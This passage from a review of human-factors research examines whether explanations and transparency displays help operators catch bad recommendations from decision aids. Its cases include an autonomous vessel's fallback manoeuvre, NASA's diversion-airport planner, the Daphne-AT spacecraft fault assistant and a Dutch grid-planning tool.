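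The figure of 60% helps explain this. Let p be the chance that Plan A is right, and suppose that accepting a bad plan costs k times as much as rejecting a good one. Without any further checking, Plan B is the better choice when

k > p / (1 − p)

With a 60% label, Plan B is better if k is more than 1.5, and with a 90% label, only if k is more than 9. If both mistakes are equally bad (k = 1), as when researchers just count right answers, an operator who can't check the plans should accept Plan A under either label. The label can still help by showing operators when to check more carefully, but the students' extra caution did not make them better at telling good plans from bad.

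McGuirl and Sarter had more success with confidence displays in a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice. When the aid's confidence was low, its advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was a good strategy. The contrast suggests that a confidence label helps most when a low rating should change the decision, and much less when it only makes people more cautious.

Designers could also let operators choose how much detail to see. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose their own level did not make them more accurate than giving them a fixed one. Most of the difficulty is in knowing which recommendation needs checking, and an operator has to know that in advance to choose the level well.

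### Which explanations help people reject a plan

The type of error probably explains some of the difference between these experiments' results. In the base-defence task, the operator knew something that the agent did not, and the explanation showed whether Plan A depended on it. In the Western Australian task, the operator had to check a finished calculation, which takes more effort, and a neat chart with a green outline around the better score can look like proof. The base-defence agent was also wrong in three of eight missions, which gave people reason to keep checking.

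If this is right, a list of what the agent left out could be more useful than a fuller account of what it included. *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays* (St. John, Manes and Osga, 2002) proposed such a list for officers choosing which aircraft should intercept an intruder. The screen would show factors missing from the algorithm, such as pilot experience, and warn officers when conditions fell outside those the algorithm was designed for. Officers could make a quick check in normal conditions and examine the underlying data otherwise. The design was based on interviews with four experts, and the paper analyses the displays without testing them on users.

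More detail can also cancel the benefit of a good explanation. The 2018 review describes experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that suggested route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. When participants knew little about the alternative route, a short reason such as "Dense fog ahead" made them less likely to follow bad suggestions uncritically. Adding the age of the report, such as "1 hour", brought uncritical acceptance back to about the level seen with no reason. Participants may not have known whether the fog was still there after an hour.

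In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants had information about both routes. The agent's reasons seemed to harm participants who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. Some participants may have needed the reasons less because they could compare the routes themselves.

Reviews of the field are more positive. According to the 2024 paper, reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) and Sargent and colleagues (2023) found that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or increasing their workload. These reviews probably share many of the same experiments, so they should not count as three independent confirmations. Overall accuracy can also rise while misuse stays the same, as it did with the 131 students. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency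 led to fewer correct rejections and made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

Explanations also varied in their effect on decision speed. They made no difference in Mercado's experiment, slowed people down in Stowers's, and sped them up in two of the Western Australian ones. An explanation should save time if it replaces a calculation the operator would otherwise do by hand, but will probably take extra time if it adds an unfamiliar forecast. Slower decisions are worthwhile if operators catch more bad plans, as they seem to have done in Stowers's experiment.

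### Do students stand in for trained crews?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students or other novices in short simulated missions. The RoboLeader participants had several tasks at once, but the 131 students in the 2024 experiment had only one, and they learned after each mission whether the advice had been right. A real operator may have several other tasks and may never find out whether Plan B would have worked better. With this feedback, the students probably learned how reliable the agent was far faster than they could have in most workplaces.

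The agents were also wrong unusually often. Few organisations would put a planner into service if it failed in a quarter of its missions, so the 90% reliable Recommender is probably the most realistic condition. It is also the condition in which transparency did not reduce misuse. If real planners are wrong in one mission out of 100, operators would probably be even more tempted to stop reading the explanations.

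Experts might still do better than students, because they know what a sensible plan looks like. The 2024 paper reports that transparency has generally improved performance in more realistic studies with experienced people, including soldiers, nuclear operators and supervisors of automated driving. It includes van de Merwe and colleagues' experiments with ship navigators among these studies. The navigators' task was much closer to real supervision than choosing between two coloured icons. They supervised automated collision avoidance, which requires judging whether the system has detected the right ships and chosen a safe manoeuvre.

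Better overall performance doesn't necessarily mean catching more bad recommendations, though. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear control-room simulators. Two of them showed crews what local automation, such as controllers and interlocks, was doing, and the third showed the activity of software that carried out procedures. These displays mainly help a crew follow the automation, so they are closer to a status display than to one that gives reasons for choosing Plan A.

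The expert studies give good reason to think transparency is useful outside the laboratory, but they don't settle whether it keeps trained crews from accepting a bad plan that looks plausible. To test that, researchers could give licensed navigators a long run of mostly sound recommendations with a few wrong ones, show half the navigators the reasons for each recommendation, and count how many wrong recommendations each group accepts.

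### A fallback manoeuvre for a vessel

The operator of a small autonomous vessel in Norway faces a version of this problem, but there the machine acts before the operator decides. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (*Foundation models on the bridge*, 2025) designed the vessel's system around draft rules from the International Maritime Organization. Under these rules, a ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for must enter a predefined fallback state, notify the operator and allow immediate human control. Its navigation system must not change the voyage plan without approval.

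Their system, Semantic Lookout, is for hazards whose meaning matters more than their shape. A diver-down flag is a small object that a vessel could easily steer around, but it also means there may be people under the water. After an anomaly detector raises an alert, the system works as follows:

1. Software separates water from everything else in a camera image and draws up to 15 short, straight paths that keep a margin from obstacles.
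2. A vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text, receives the image with the paths numbered.
3. The model picks one path, or option 0, which means holding position.
4. The vessel follows the path at one knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

The model also writes three notes of up to 15 words each on what is visible, what this implies and what to do. For a diver-down flag, they might read "Diver flag ahead", "People may be underwater" and "Hold position". The notes give much the same kinds of information as the transparency model, and they are about as much as an operator can read while taking over with a joystick.

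With Plan A and Plan B, nothing happens until the operator chooses. Here the manoeuvre goes ahead by default, because operators need time to take control. Christensen and colleagues cite trials on inland vessels in which taking over can be expected to need more than 20 seconds even in simple situations, and a survey suggesting that it can take minutes on merchant ships. In another study they cite, operators did worse supervising three vessels than one, and the outcome also depended materially on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

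At one knot, the vessel travels about 10 metres in 20 seconds and 93 metres in three minutes. The model chooses from a single image and does not revise its choice. That seems reasonable for a delay of 20 seconds, but over three minutes a swimmer or another boat could move into the vessel's path.

The operator's joystick takes effect immediately but not at full strength. The combined command is

(1 − α) × machine command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator command

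where α rises from 0 to 1 as control passes to the operator. At first the operator's input counts for half and the machine's counts in full. If both push equally hard in opposite directions, the operator cancels the machine only when α reaches one third. This makes for a smooth handover and lets the vessel return to automatic control if the signal drops. But an operator trying to reverse a bad manoeuvre needs to know that the first push may only weaken it.

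Christensen and colleagues tested the system on 40 harbour scenes showing diver flags, people in the water, and fires and warning signs added with an image-generation model. Models that responded in under 10 seconds were almost as accurate as slower ones at interpreting the scenes. The system's choices matched human judgement better than simple rules based only on geometry did, and they took the vessel further from fires. In a run on the water, the whole sequence worked, from alert to manoeuvre to human control. Newer models would probably do better.

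There is far less evidence about operators. The handover interface had only a formative test, which designers use to improve a prototype. Such a test can find confusing labels, but it isn't meant to measure whether the notes help people catch a bad manoeuvre. If the model times out, gives an invalid answer or has no safe path to choose from, the vessel holds its position by default and notifies the operator. This default also needs testing with operators. Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping is not always possible and can sometimes increase the danger, so operators may have the least time to respond when the model has helped them least.

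## NASA's ranked list of diversion airports

An airliner in trouble at cruising altitude may have hundreds of airports within reach, far too many to present as a choice between two plans. NASA researchers wrote software that scores the runways and gives the operator a ranked list. The first version, the Emergency Landing Planner, was for pilots of damaged aircraft. The researchers later turned it into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, for a person on the ground who follows up to 30 flights and helps any that need to divert. That person can see which factors produced the ranking and change their weights. People who tried this feature liked it, but the tests so far don't show that it helped them choose better airports.

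### The Emergency Landing Planner

The planner that Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues (2009), in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, describe ranks landing sites by the expected number of deaths, including people on the ground. For the flight to the airport, the estimate is

people on board × (1 − chance of keeping control along the route)

Similar estimates cover the approach, the runway and the airport's emergency services. In the approach formula, visibility of three miles or more adds no risk, and visibility below half a mile reduces the chance of a safe approach to zero. Between those limits, the planner multiplies that chance by (visibility − 0.5) / 2.5, so one mile of visibility cuts it to a fifth. The runway formula assumes an aircraft needs about 40 feet of runway for each knot of ground speed. A damaged aircraft that has to land at 180 knots therefore needs 7,200 feet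 in still air but only 6,000 feet into a 30-knot headwind.

The researchers chose some of the planner's numbers by judgement. They wanted a rough ranking of the options and did not intend to show pilots the numbers.

*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, 2011) tested five crews of professional airline pilots in a full-motion simulator for two days each. In each run, the wing or tail was damaged, and the crew chose where to land using one of three aids: a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, a ranked list without routes, or the full planner.

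In mild weather, the planner gave crews no measurable advantage, because a large airport with a long runway was usually nearby and easy to find. In bad weather, crews had to look at many airports before finding an acceptable one. In a few of the hardest cases, they took more than 20 minutes to decide with the basic list, but only four or five minutes with the planner. Damage severity made no clear difference, perhaps because software that compensates for damage kept the aircraft steady while crews compared options. Meuleau and colleagues call many of their results anecdotal. The study had few crews, who learned the scenarios and seemed tired by the second afternoon.

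Several crews headed for a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs even though it ranked low. Visibility there was one mile in blowing snow, with a strong crosswind, and almost every crew that tried to land there crashed. The top-ranked runway was only 7,000 feet long, but it had good visibility and a strong headwind, and the crews who chose it generally landed safely. The crews who chose Colorado Springs made the opposite mistake from some of the pilots rerouting around storms, who had accepted a poor suggestion.

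The cockpit screen may have contributed. It had no colour and little space, so it marked each airport's main risks with two-letter codes, such as CE for a low cloud ceiling. A crew could see that an airport had a problem, but had to open another page to find out how bad it was. The crews also had some good reasons to disagree with the ranking. The researchers found that their model gave too little weight to crosswinds when the rudder was damaged and ignored rough ground near the approach, which the pilots considered.

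### A planner for the ground

NASA was also studying whether a large airliner could fly with one pilot, supported by a ground operator who takes over some of the co-pilot's work. Dao, Koltai and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*, tested the planner with 35 airline pilots in the ground role. The procedures required the pilots to settle on the top recommendation, so their final choices don't indicate how much they trusted the planner. In 27% of trials, they apparently did not understand why the planner had ranked that airport first. One pilot complained that it hadn't explained why it passed over the closest airport.

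*Human-Automation Teaming* (Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, 2018), a history of the project, describes a further test with five dispatchers and five pilots. By then the planner had its new name and adjustable weights, but the weights are of little use to an operator who can't see what they change. One participant was still "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing" and relied more on personal judgement.

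The next version therefore showed the weights and the factors together. In NASA's approach, which it calls human-autonomy teaming, the software shows its reasons, and the operator directs the work and can respond by changing the software's priorities.

### From an alert to a new route

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) describes the ground station, whose main display lists up to 30 aircraft. Software checks whether each aircraft is following its clearance and route, whether bad weather lies ahead or at the destination, whether the destination airport is open, and whether anything on board has failed. It also alerts the operator when a pilot fails to acknowledge a cockpit alert.

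Alerts have three priorities. Red means someone must deal with the situation immediately, amber means it can wait, and green means the message is only advisory. A separate mark, which NASA calls burdening, shows whether the operator has to act or whether the pilot or another agent is responsible. Separating the two is sensible because a fire that the pilot is already dealing with is urgent but may not yet require the operator to act.

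If the aircraft may need to divert, the operator selects one of 13 plays. A play is a scripted response to a type of event, such as a medical emergency, that divides the tasks between the operator and the automation. Selecting a play opens a checklist with the operator's tasks in white and the automation's in blue, and starts the planner with weights that the designers preset for that event.

The planner then lists airports in ranked order, above a table that compares them on risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care. Where possible, the table gives real quantities, such as nautical miles, instead of an abstract score. A map shows the route to the selected airport, with runway and weather information. The operator can examine other airports, including ones the planner did not recommend, or move the sliders that set the weights and ask for a new list.

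Once the operator and the pilot agree, the operator sends the route to the aircraft and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it. Battiste and colleagues say operators may delegate tasks to the software, but only a human can execute the final action. If nobody responds, the aircraft should stay on its existing route under its own pilot.

A ground operator responsible for 30 aircraft may still neglect the other 29 while helping one. In an earlier experiment in the series, operators stopped rerouting other flights when a captain asked for help. Battiste and colleagues concluded that a coworker should take over those flights, as dispatchers often arrange already. An airline that gave each operator 30 aircraft would therefore need spare staff for emergencies, however good the planner was.

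### Cheyenne or Denver?

Brandt and colleagues give an example in which the planner ranks Cheyenne first for a medical emergency. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne has a trauma centre three nautical miles from its airport, and Denver's is further from its own. The medical play gives extra weight to medical care and arrival time.

The figures below are invented to show how such a ranking can work. Each airport gets a score out of ten on each factor, where ten is best, and its overall score is a weighted average:

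overall score = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

| Factor | Cheyenne's score | Denver's score | Preset weight | Changed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Fuel | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Arrival time | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Distance | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Airline services | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Medical care | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

With the preset weights, Cheyenne scores 102/14, or 7.29, and Denver scores 98/14, or 7.00. If the operator cares more about an early arrival than the hospital, and so raises the arrival slider by one point and lowers the hospital slider by one, Denver leads by 7.21 to 7.07. The two airports are nearly tied, but a plain ranked list doesn't show how close they are.

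The example also counts Denver's closeness three times, because fuel, arrival time and distance largely measure the same thing. Designers could easily make the same mistake in a real planner. Without the fuel and distance rows, Cheyenne would stay ahead even after the operator's change, by 7.25 to 7.08.

Sometimes the operator can choose an airport without using weights. Suppose the flight to Denver is five minutes shorter than the flight to Cheyenne, but Denver's trauma centre is seven nautical miles further from its airport. An ambulance averaging 30 knots (about 35 miles an hour) would need 14 extra minutes, so the passenger would reach a trauma centre nine minutes sooner by way of Cheyenne. If paramedics at the gate can give the urgent treatment, the passenger would get it five minutes sooner at Denver. The right airport depends on what the passenger needs, which the operator may know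 from the crew and the planner may not. The operator can take that need into account more easily with a table that shows the distance to the hospital than with a single overall score.

### The flight-following study

Brandt and colleagues tested the station with four dispatchers and two airline pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each person ran two 50-minute scenarios, each with roughly six diversions. One scenario included the electronic checklist, the table of factors and the adjustable weights. In the other, participants had the plays and the ranked list, but a paper checklist and no table or adjustable weights. The order varied between participants.

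After each scenario, they rated several statements from 1 to 9. The table gives the average ratings and p, the probability of a difference at least this large if the features had no effect.

| Statement | With features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | 0.01 |
| Confident that the recommended diversions were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.17 |
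| The recommended diversions were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | 0.41 |
| Would rely on it for a very hard, hurried task | 8.00 | 7.33 | 0.24 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. All five favour the new features, and a study of six people could easily miss a real improvement. But if the five comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p value of 0.01 or lower by chance about 5% of the time. The significant result is also for confidence, and greater confidence is an improvement only if the diversions justified it.

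All six participants preferred the version with the new features, and they rated the weights an average of 8.33 out of 9 for usefulness in choosing a diversion. One said that no dispatcher would be comfortable deciding "without knowing why". The participants could tell which version was new, which may have raised the ratings. They were still reluctant to let the planner make the decision, and one said it "needs some TLC to be trusted".

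### Where the extra time went

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, the companion paper by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues (2017), reports that the same six people rated their workload lower with the new features but took longer to change a flight plan, averaging 101.2 seconds per change compared with 63.7 seconds without them (p = 0.026). With the features, they looked at the planner for 26 seconds longer, the map for 17 seconds longer, and other displays for six seconds less.

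Moving the sliders accounts for only part of the delay. Even when operators didn't move them, they looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, versus 27.5 seconds in the basic version, presumably because they were reading the table. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers almost five nautical miles in the extra 37.5 seconds. That could matter during a wheel-well fire, though hardly when the problem is fog at an airport an hour away.

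Time on other displays, including flight instruments and airport charts, fell from 15.5 to 9.6 seconds, though the drop is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Strybel and colleagues treat time spent on these displays as a possible sign that operators are verifying the recommendation, so operators may have become more confident while checking less. This would be reasonable if the table already contained what they needed, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. In Sadler, Battiste and colleagues' 2016 experiment on explanations, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, pilots also looked at fewer alternatives when the planner displayed a low risk for its first choice.

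Operators used the sliders most for the lavatory fire, when five of the six changed the weight on distance. Two adjusted the weights for bad weather at an airport, one for the wheel-well fire and one for the medical emergency. The distance preset for a lavatory fire is probably wrong if so many operators change it. An airline could record such changes and use them to revise the presets, much as a plant reviews alarms that nobody acts on.

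Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time produced better diversions, but neither paper scores the diversions that operators chose. It is also unclear which features made the difference. Brandt and colleagues say the map displayed the planner's reasons in both versions, while Strybel and colleagues show the reasons only in the version with the new features. In a stronger test, experienced dispatchers would judge the chosen airports without knowing which version the operator had used, and the planner's first choice would be bad in some cases.

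### The planner in the cockpit

NASA next put the planner on a tablet in a simulated cockpit, where 12 airline pilots each flew three emergencies with the new features and three without. Battiste and colleagues report that the pilots preferred having the features, but that their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ with and without them. Five pilots never moved a slider. The delay seen at the ground station did not recur in the cockpit.

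In the most serious emergencies, only four pilots accepted the top-ranked airport with the new features, and six accepted it without them. Four pilots rejected every airport on the list with the features, and three did so without them. They may have had good reasons, but the ranking seems to have influenced pilots least when a quick, sound recommendation would be most valuable.

*Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming to an Advanced Ground Station* (Ho, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) describes software that, once the operator selects a play, can find diversion airports and send new routes to aircraft by itself when this is "safe and appropriate". That could save time when an airport closes and many flights need new destinations at once. It would also make the preset weights much more important, because the software could send a route before the operator had looked at the table or adjusted a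 slider.

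## An assistant for spacecraft faults

NASA's diversion planner assumes that a pilot and a ground operator can talk without delay, but astronauts on the way to Mars will not be able to. Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher note in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) that a message can take up to 22 minutes each way, so a crew running low on oxygen might wait 44 minutes for an answer to its first question.

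Researchers at Texas A&M University built Daphne-AT, a software assistant to help astronauts handle such faults themselves. It checks life-support readings, suggests causes and displays written repair procedures. Students resolved many more faults with it than without it, but it did not significantly change how long more experienced people took in a NASA habitat.

### Four astronauts in place of 80 experts

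A fault on the International Space Station shows how much work a distant crew would take over from teams on the ground. *Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs the fault, which occurred on 11 December 2013, when a cooling pump shut itself down because the fluid in its loop had become too cold. That put roughly half of the station's equipment at risk of overheating.

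Mission control told the astronauts to carry on with their normal work. More than 80 experts in 22 disciplines support the station from the ground. Within minutes, controllers there started to recover the pump, while others worked out which equipment they could switch off. After half an hour they realised the loop was still too cold, even though they had commanded a valve to bypass the cooling completely. Engineers went through the valve's history and manufacturing data, which existed only on the ground. The repair eventually required a spacewalk.

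Parisi and colleagues then imagine the same fault on the way to Mars, with a crew of four. In the first half-hour, the crew would have to make sense of more than 30 alarms, about the rate that plant engineers call a flood. They would also have to discover that the valve had jammed open. A crew that trusted the command, much as the operators at Three Mile Island did with their relief valve, would think the loop was safe. Meanwhile, the cold fluid could freeze a heat exchanger and cause an ammonia leak. The pump recovery would have to start within about an hour, which leaves time for at most one exchange with Earth.

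### From a falling oxygen level to a repair

*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Dutta et al., 2021) describes Daphne-AT's two main sources of information. One is a live feed of readings from a NASA simulator of life-support systems. The other is a knowledge graph, a database that stores items and the links between them. Its several hundred items and links connect each component to the anomalies that can affect it and each anomaly to the procedures that resolve it. The researchers built the graph mainly from the procedures for the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a mock spacecraft habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center.

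Texas A&M Engineering gives a drop in oxygen as an example of a fault the assistant can handle. With the candidate causes invented, the sequence might run as follows:

1. The software compares each reading with its normal range. Oxygen falls below the lower limit, and the crew get an alert.
2. The software looks for known anomalies that fit the current readings. It finds a failed oxygen generator and a faulty oxygen sensor.
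3. An astronaut looks at the candidate causes and can ask about the components and procedures involved.
4. The software follows the link from the likeliest cause to its repair procedure and displays the steps.
5. The astronaut carries out the steps and checks whether the oxygen reading recovers.

The astronaut can reject the diagnosis at step 3 or 4 by choosing another cause or ignoring the procedure. Daphne-AT only recommends repairs, so if nobody responds, the fault continues. But the astronaut can't correct the software. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, explain that the first version of Daphne-AT could not use anything the crew observed. If a hand-held meter showed plenty of oxygen, the astronaut would have good reason to suspect the sensor, but the software would keep basing its diagnosis on the same readings.

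The team therefore began work on a version that would request evidence from the astronaut. If the readings fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor, it would prompt the astronaut to look at the filter, then update the diagnosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clog is twice as likely as a faulty sensor given the readings, and that the filter would look clean 10% of the time if it was clogged and 90% of the time if the sensor was faulty. If the astronaut sees a clean filter, the odds of a clog go from 2:1 to (2 × 0.1):(1 × 0.9), so its probability falls from 67% to 18%.

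Crew members would ideally report such observations by voice, because their hands may be full. The team tried a speech interface in HERA but dropped it for that series of missions. Speech recognition worked much worse there than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes. The team also had to add a special dictionary to help the software tell "two" from "to" and "too".

### The 12-person experiment

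The main laboratory test had 12 graduate students as participants. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) gives their average age as 24.8. Each student worked in a virtual 3D model of the habitat and tried to resolve five anomalies with the assistant and five without it, in separate sessions.

| Average per session | With Daphne-AT | Without | p |
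|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 5.19 | 4.41 | 0.052 |

The students also finished faster with the assistant, and the share of anomalies they resolved rose from 54% to 82%.

The difference in situation awareness narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers measured it with the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, a questionnaire that participants fill in about themselves. It combines three ratings:

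awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Two of the three ratings, understanding and demand, improved with the assistant. The total may have changed less clearly because students who found the task easier also gave it less attention, which lowers the score. Paying less attention would be harmless on a routine repair but could matter if the diagnosis was wrong. Because the students rated themselves, we can't tell from the ratings whether they understood the fault or only felt that they did.

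The assistant detects the anomaly, suggests a cause and finds the procedure, and any of these could account for most of the benefit. If the students mainly saved time looking for the right page, a well-indexed manual might work almost as well, without the risk of a misleading diagnosis. Researchers could test this by adding a group with searchable procedures but no diagnosis, much as the Torino plant experiment did.

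The test also suited the assistant's knowledge, because the students followed HERA's procedures, which were the main source for the knowledge graph. The right answer was therefore probably in the database nearly every time. This is a fair test for familiar faults, but it can't show how the assistant would handle a new one.

A real crew could still get advice from mission control, but it would arrive late. An experiment in the Austrian Space Forum's *AMADEE-24 Science Series* (2024) therefore offers a more realistic comparison than an assistant against no help. People on a simulated space mission did a task with no support, with an AI chatbot, with a support centre on a 10-minute delay, or with both the chatbot and the centre. A design like this can show whether an assistant adds anything to slow expert advice, and whether a crew still waits for the experts when the assistant might disagree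 with them.

### Results from NASA's habitat

HERA was a harder test because its crews included NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals, and each crew lived in the habitat for 45 days. A later update by Selva, Josan and colleagues, also titled *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, describes the first mission, from October to December 2021. Each of the four crew members worked alone on six anomalies, three with the assistant and three without. The crew then worked as a group on six more complex anomalies, using the assistant for half of them. Early results were positive for performance, workload and situation awareness.

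Texas A&M Engineering reports that the speed advantage did not hold over the full set of missions, where Daphne-AT had no significant effect on how long participants took to resolve anomalies. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thinks this is partly because the professionals had more training and experience, more time with the assistant and more chances to resolve different anomalies. The notes to This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025), a podcast interview with Selva, also list emergency charts, training and interface design among the practical issues. Software that finds the right chart is less helpful to trained crew members who can already find it quickly.

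Sample size probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the HERA and laboratory results. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) reports 16 participants over four missions, though Texas A&M Engineering mentions eight crews of four. If 16 people each resolved three anomalies alone with the assistant, they made 48 attempts, compared with 60 in the laboratory. The HERA test could have missed a modest benefit, but an effect as large as the one in the laboratory students should have been fairly easy to detect.

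Experienced professionals working alone also seemed to trust the assistant slightly less than students did. On a standard questionnaire about trust in automation, the students averaged 30.67, while the HERA participants averaged 25.95 alone and 30.60 in groups. The 4.7-point gap between the students and the professionals working alone has a standard error of about 4.1, so it may well be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, it is not necessarily a problem, because people who can diagnose a fault themselves have less reason to rely on software.

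### Wrong and uncertain diagnoses

A later experiment varied how often the assistant was right, which the first ones had not done. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an AI agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed anomalies in two sessions, one with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without.

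The agent's accuracy affected people's performance, workload and confidence in their own answers, but had no significant effect on their trust in the agent. This suggests that their trust was poorly calibrated, although the groups were small and the experiment could have missed a real difference. Because their confidence changed with the agent's accuracy, people may have noticed that something was wrong without blaming the agent.

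Explanations improved performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence. But as in the Western Australian experiments, better overall performance may not mean that people caught more of the wrong diagnoses. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study in which clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. People in the study relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own view. To limit this reliance, astronauts could write down a first guess before opening the assistant's diagnosis, but the delay would be hard to justify while the oxygen level was falling quickly.

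Sometimes two causes of a fault are about equally likely. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, compared basic explanations, which described each cause's likelihood in words, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in those cases. An assistant could therefore keep its explanation short when one cause is clearly the most likely and add detail when the causes are close. However, the advanced explanations included both numbers and detailed justifications, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

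How accurate does the assistant need to be? The laboratory results allow a rough estimate. Assume that its diagnoses there were always right and that a wrong diagnosis would make every repair fail. If a is the share of diagnoses that are right, people would resolve a × 82% of anomalies, compared with 54% unaided, so the assistant would break even at

a = 54 / 82 = 66%

That required accuracy is low, and it would be even lower if people caught some of the assistant's errors. But the estimate treats a failed repair as no worse than an unrepaired fault. On a spacecraft, a wrong repair could use up one of the few spare parts or switch off working equipment, so the assistant would have to be right much more often. It would also have to be right more often to help the HERA professionals, who seem to have had less to gain.

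### Faults with no written procedure

Linking diagnoses to written procedures lets experts check every repair before launch, but the graph contains only the anomalies its builders thought of. When a new fault occurs, this kind of software can either report that nothing matches or offer the closest known anomaly. Offering the closest match is more dangerous because the crew may mistake it for a real diagnosis.

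Parisi and colleagues point out that when a complex system fails in an unexpected way, there is no predetermined course of action. Procedures probably cover only part of many real faults. In 2013, the controllers had a procedure for recovering the pump, but they needed days of workarounds for the jammed valve. A crew with Daphne-AT might handle the first hour well and then run out of written procedures.

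Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions* (2026) reports that in January NASA asked companies about software that could write and validate new procedures for unanticipated faults and predict how long the crew had before a fault caused further damage. Validating a new procedure is likely to be harder than writing it, since it would not have had the years of expert review that a normal procedure gets, and the crew might have to judge it in minutes.

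NASA is also developing a language-model assistant for the engineers who handle faults on its Orion spacecraft. According to NASA, it draws on flight rules and past fault records, shows its sources and runs without a cloud connection. An onboard version could give a crew some of the records that only ground teams had in 2013, though searching old records is much easier than devising a safe repair.

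The October 2026 prototype by Lopez-Francos and colleagues focuses on finding the cause of a fault. They based their test on a false alarm of 14 January 2015, when the space station's software reported a possible ammonia leak and shut off ventilation, and the crew sheltered in the Russian segment. Controllers found no other sign of a leak and traced the alarm to a faulty data unit, and restarting the unit cleared the alarm.

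In the prototype, the software ranks possible causes and prompts the crew to report any irritation, haze or unusual noises. It then sends a robot to inspect the suspect equipment, so nobody has to enter air that may be toxic. The crew can accept, modify, decline or defer its proposals. The software may choose from a fixed list of ways to gather information, with checks on each request, but anything that changes the spacecraft needs the crew's consent, apart from safety responses that people have approved in advance. This division is sensible because an unnecessary inspection usually wastes only time.

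The software also records a failed measurement separately from one that found no ammonia. A clean reading beside the suspect equipment doesn't cover the whole cabin, so the crew stay isolated until an independent air test confirms the cabin is safe. The repair still comes from a stored procedure, as in Daphne-AT.

The whole sequence worked in a demonstration with real robots, simulated spacecraft data and a simulated ammonia reading. Lopez-Francos and colleagues have not yet measured whether the assistant helps people diagnose faults. They suggest testing accuracy, workload, trust and decision quality in a mock habitat. They also plan to test the assistant with missing, late and conflicting evidence, which a crew would probably face in a real emergency.

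## Sets of alternative plans in a power-grid control room

Operators planning the next day's electricity flows have part of an evening to compare several plans, and often none is clearly best. TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has a tool called GridOptions that shows day-long plans in a table. Unlike NASA's ranked list of airports, the table does not recommend one, and the operator makes the choice. Calculations suggest that the plans can relieve overloaded lines, but there is very little evidence about whether they help operators make better decisions.

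### Forecast overloads

A power line can overheat if it carries too much current, so each line has a limit. Each evening, TenneT's operators use forecasts of supply and demand to check the load on every line for each hour of the next day. They check the intact grid, known as N-0, and the grid after the loss of any one component, known as N-1. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each at 60% of its limit. If one failed, the other would have to carry 120%. Many forecast overloads would occur only after a failure like this. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a design thesis based on TenneT's control room, Koster (2025) notes that operators sometimes accept N-1 loads of 100% to 120% for a while, despite the risk that a component will fail and cause the overload.

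One remedy is redispatch, in which the grid operator pays power stations to change their output. Another is to reroute the power, which costs much less. In a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two electrically separate parts, which changes the paths the power can take.

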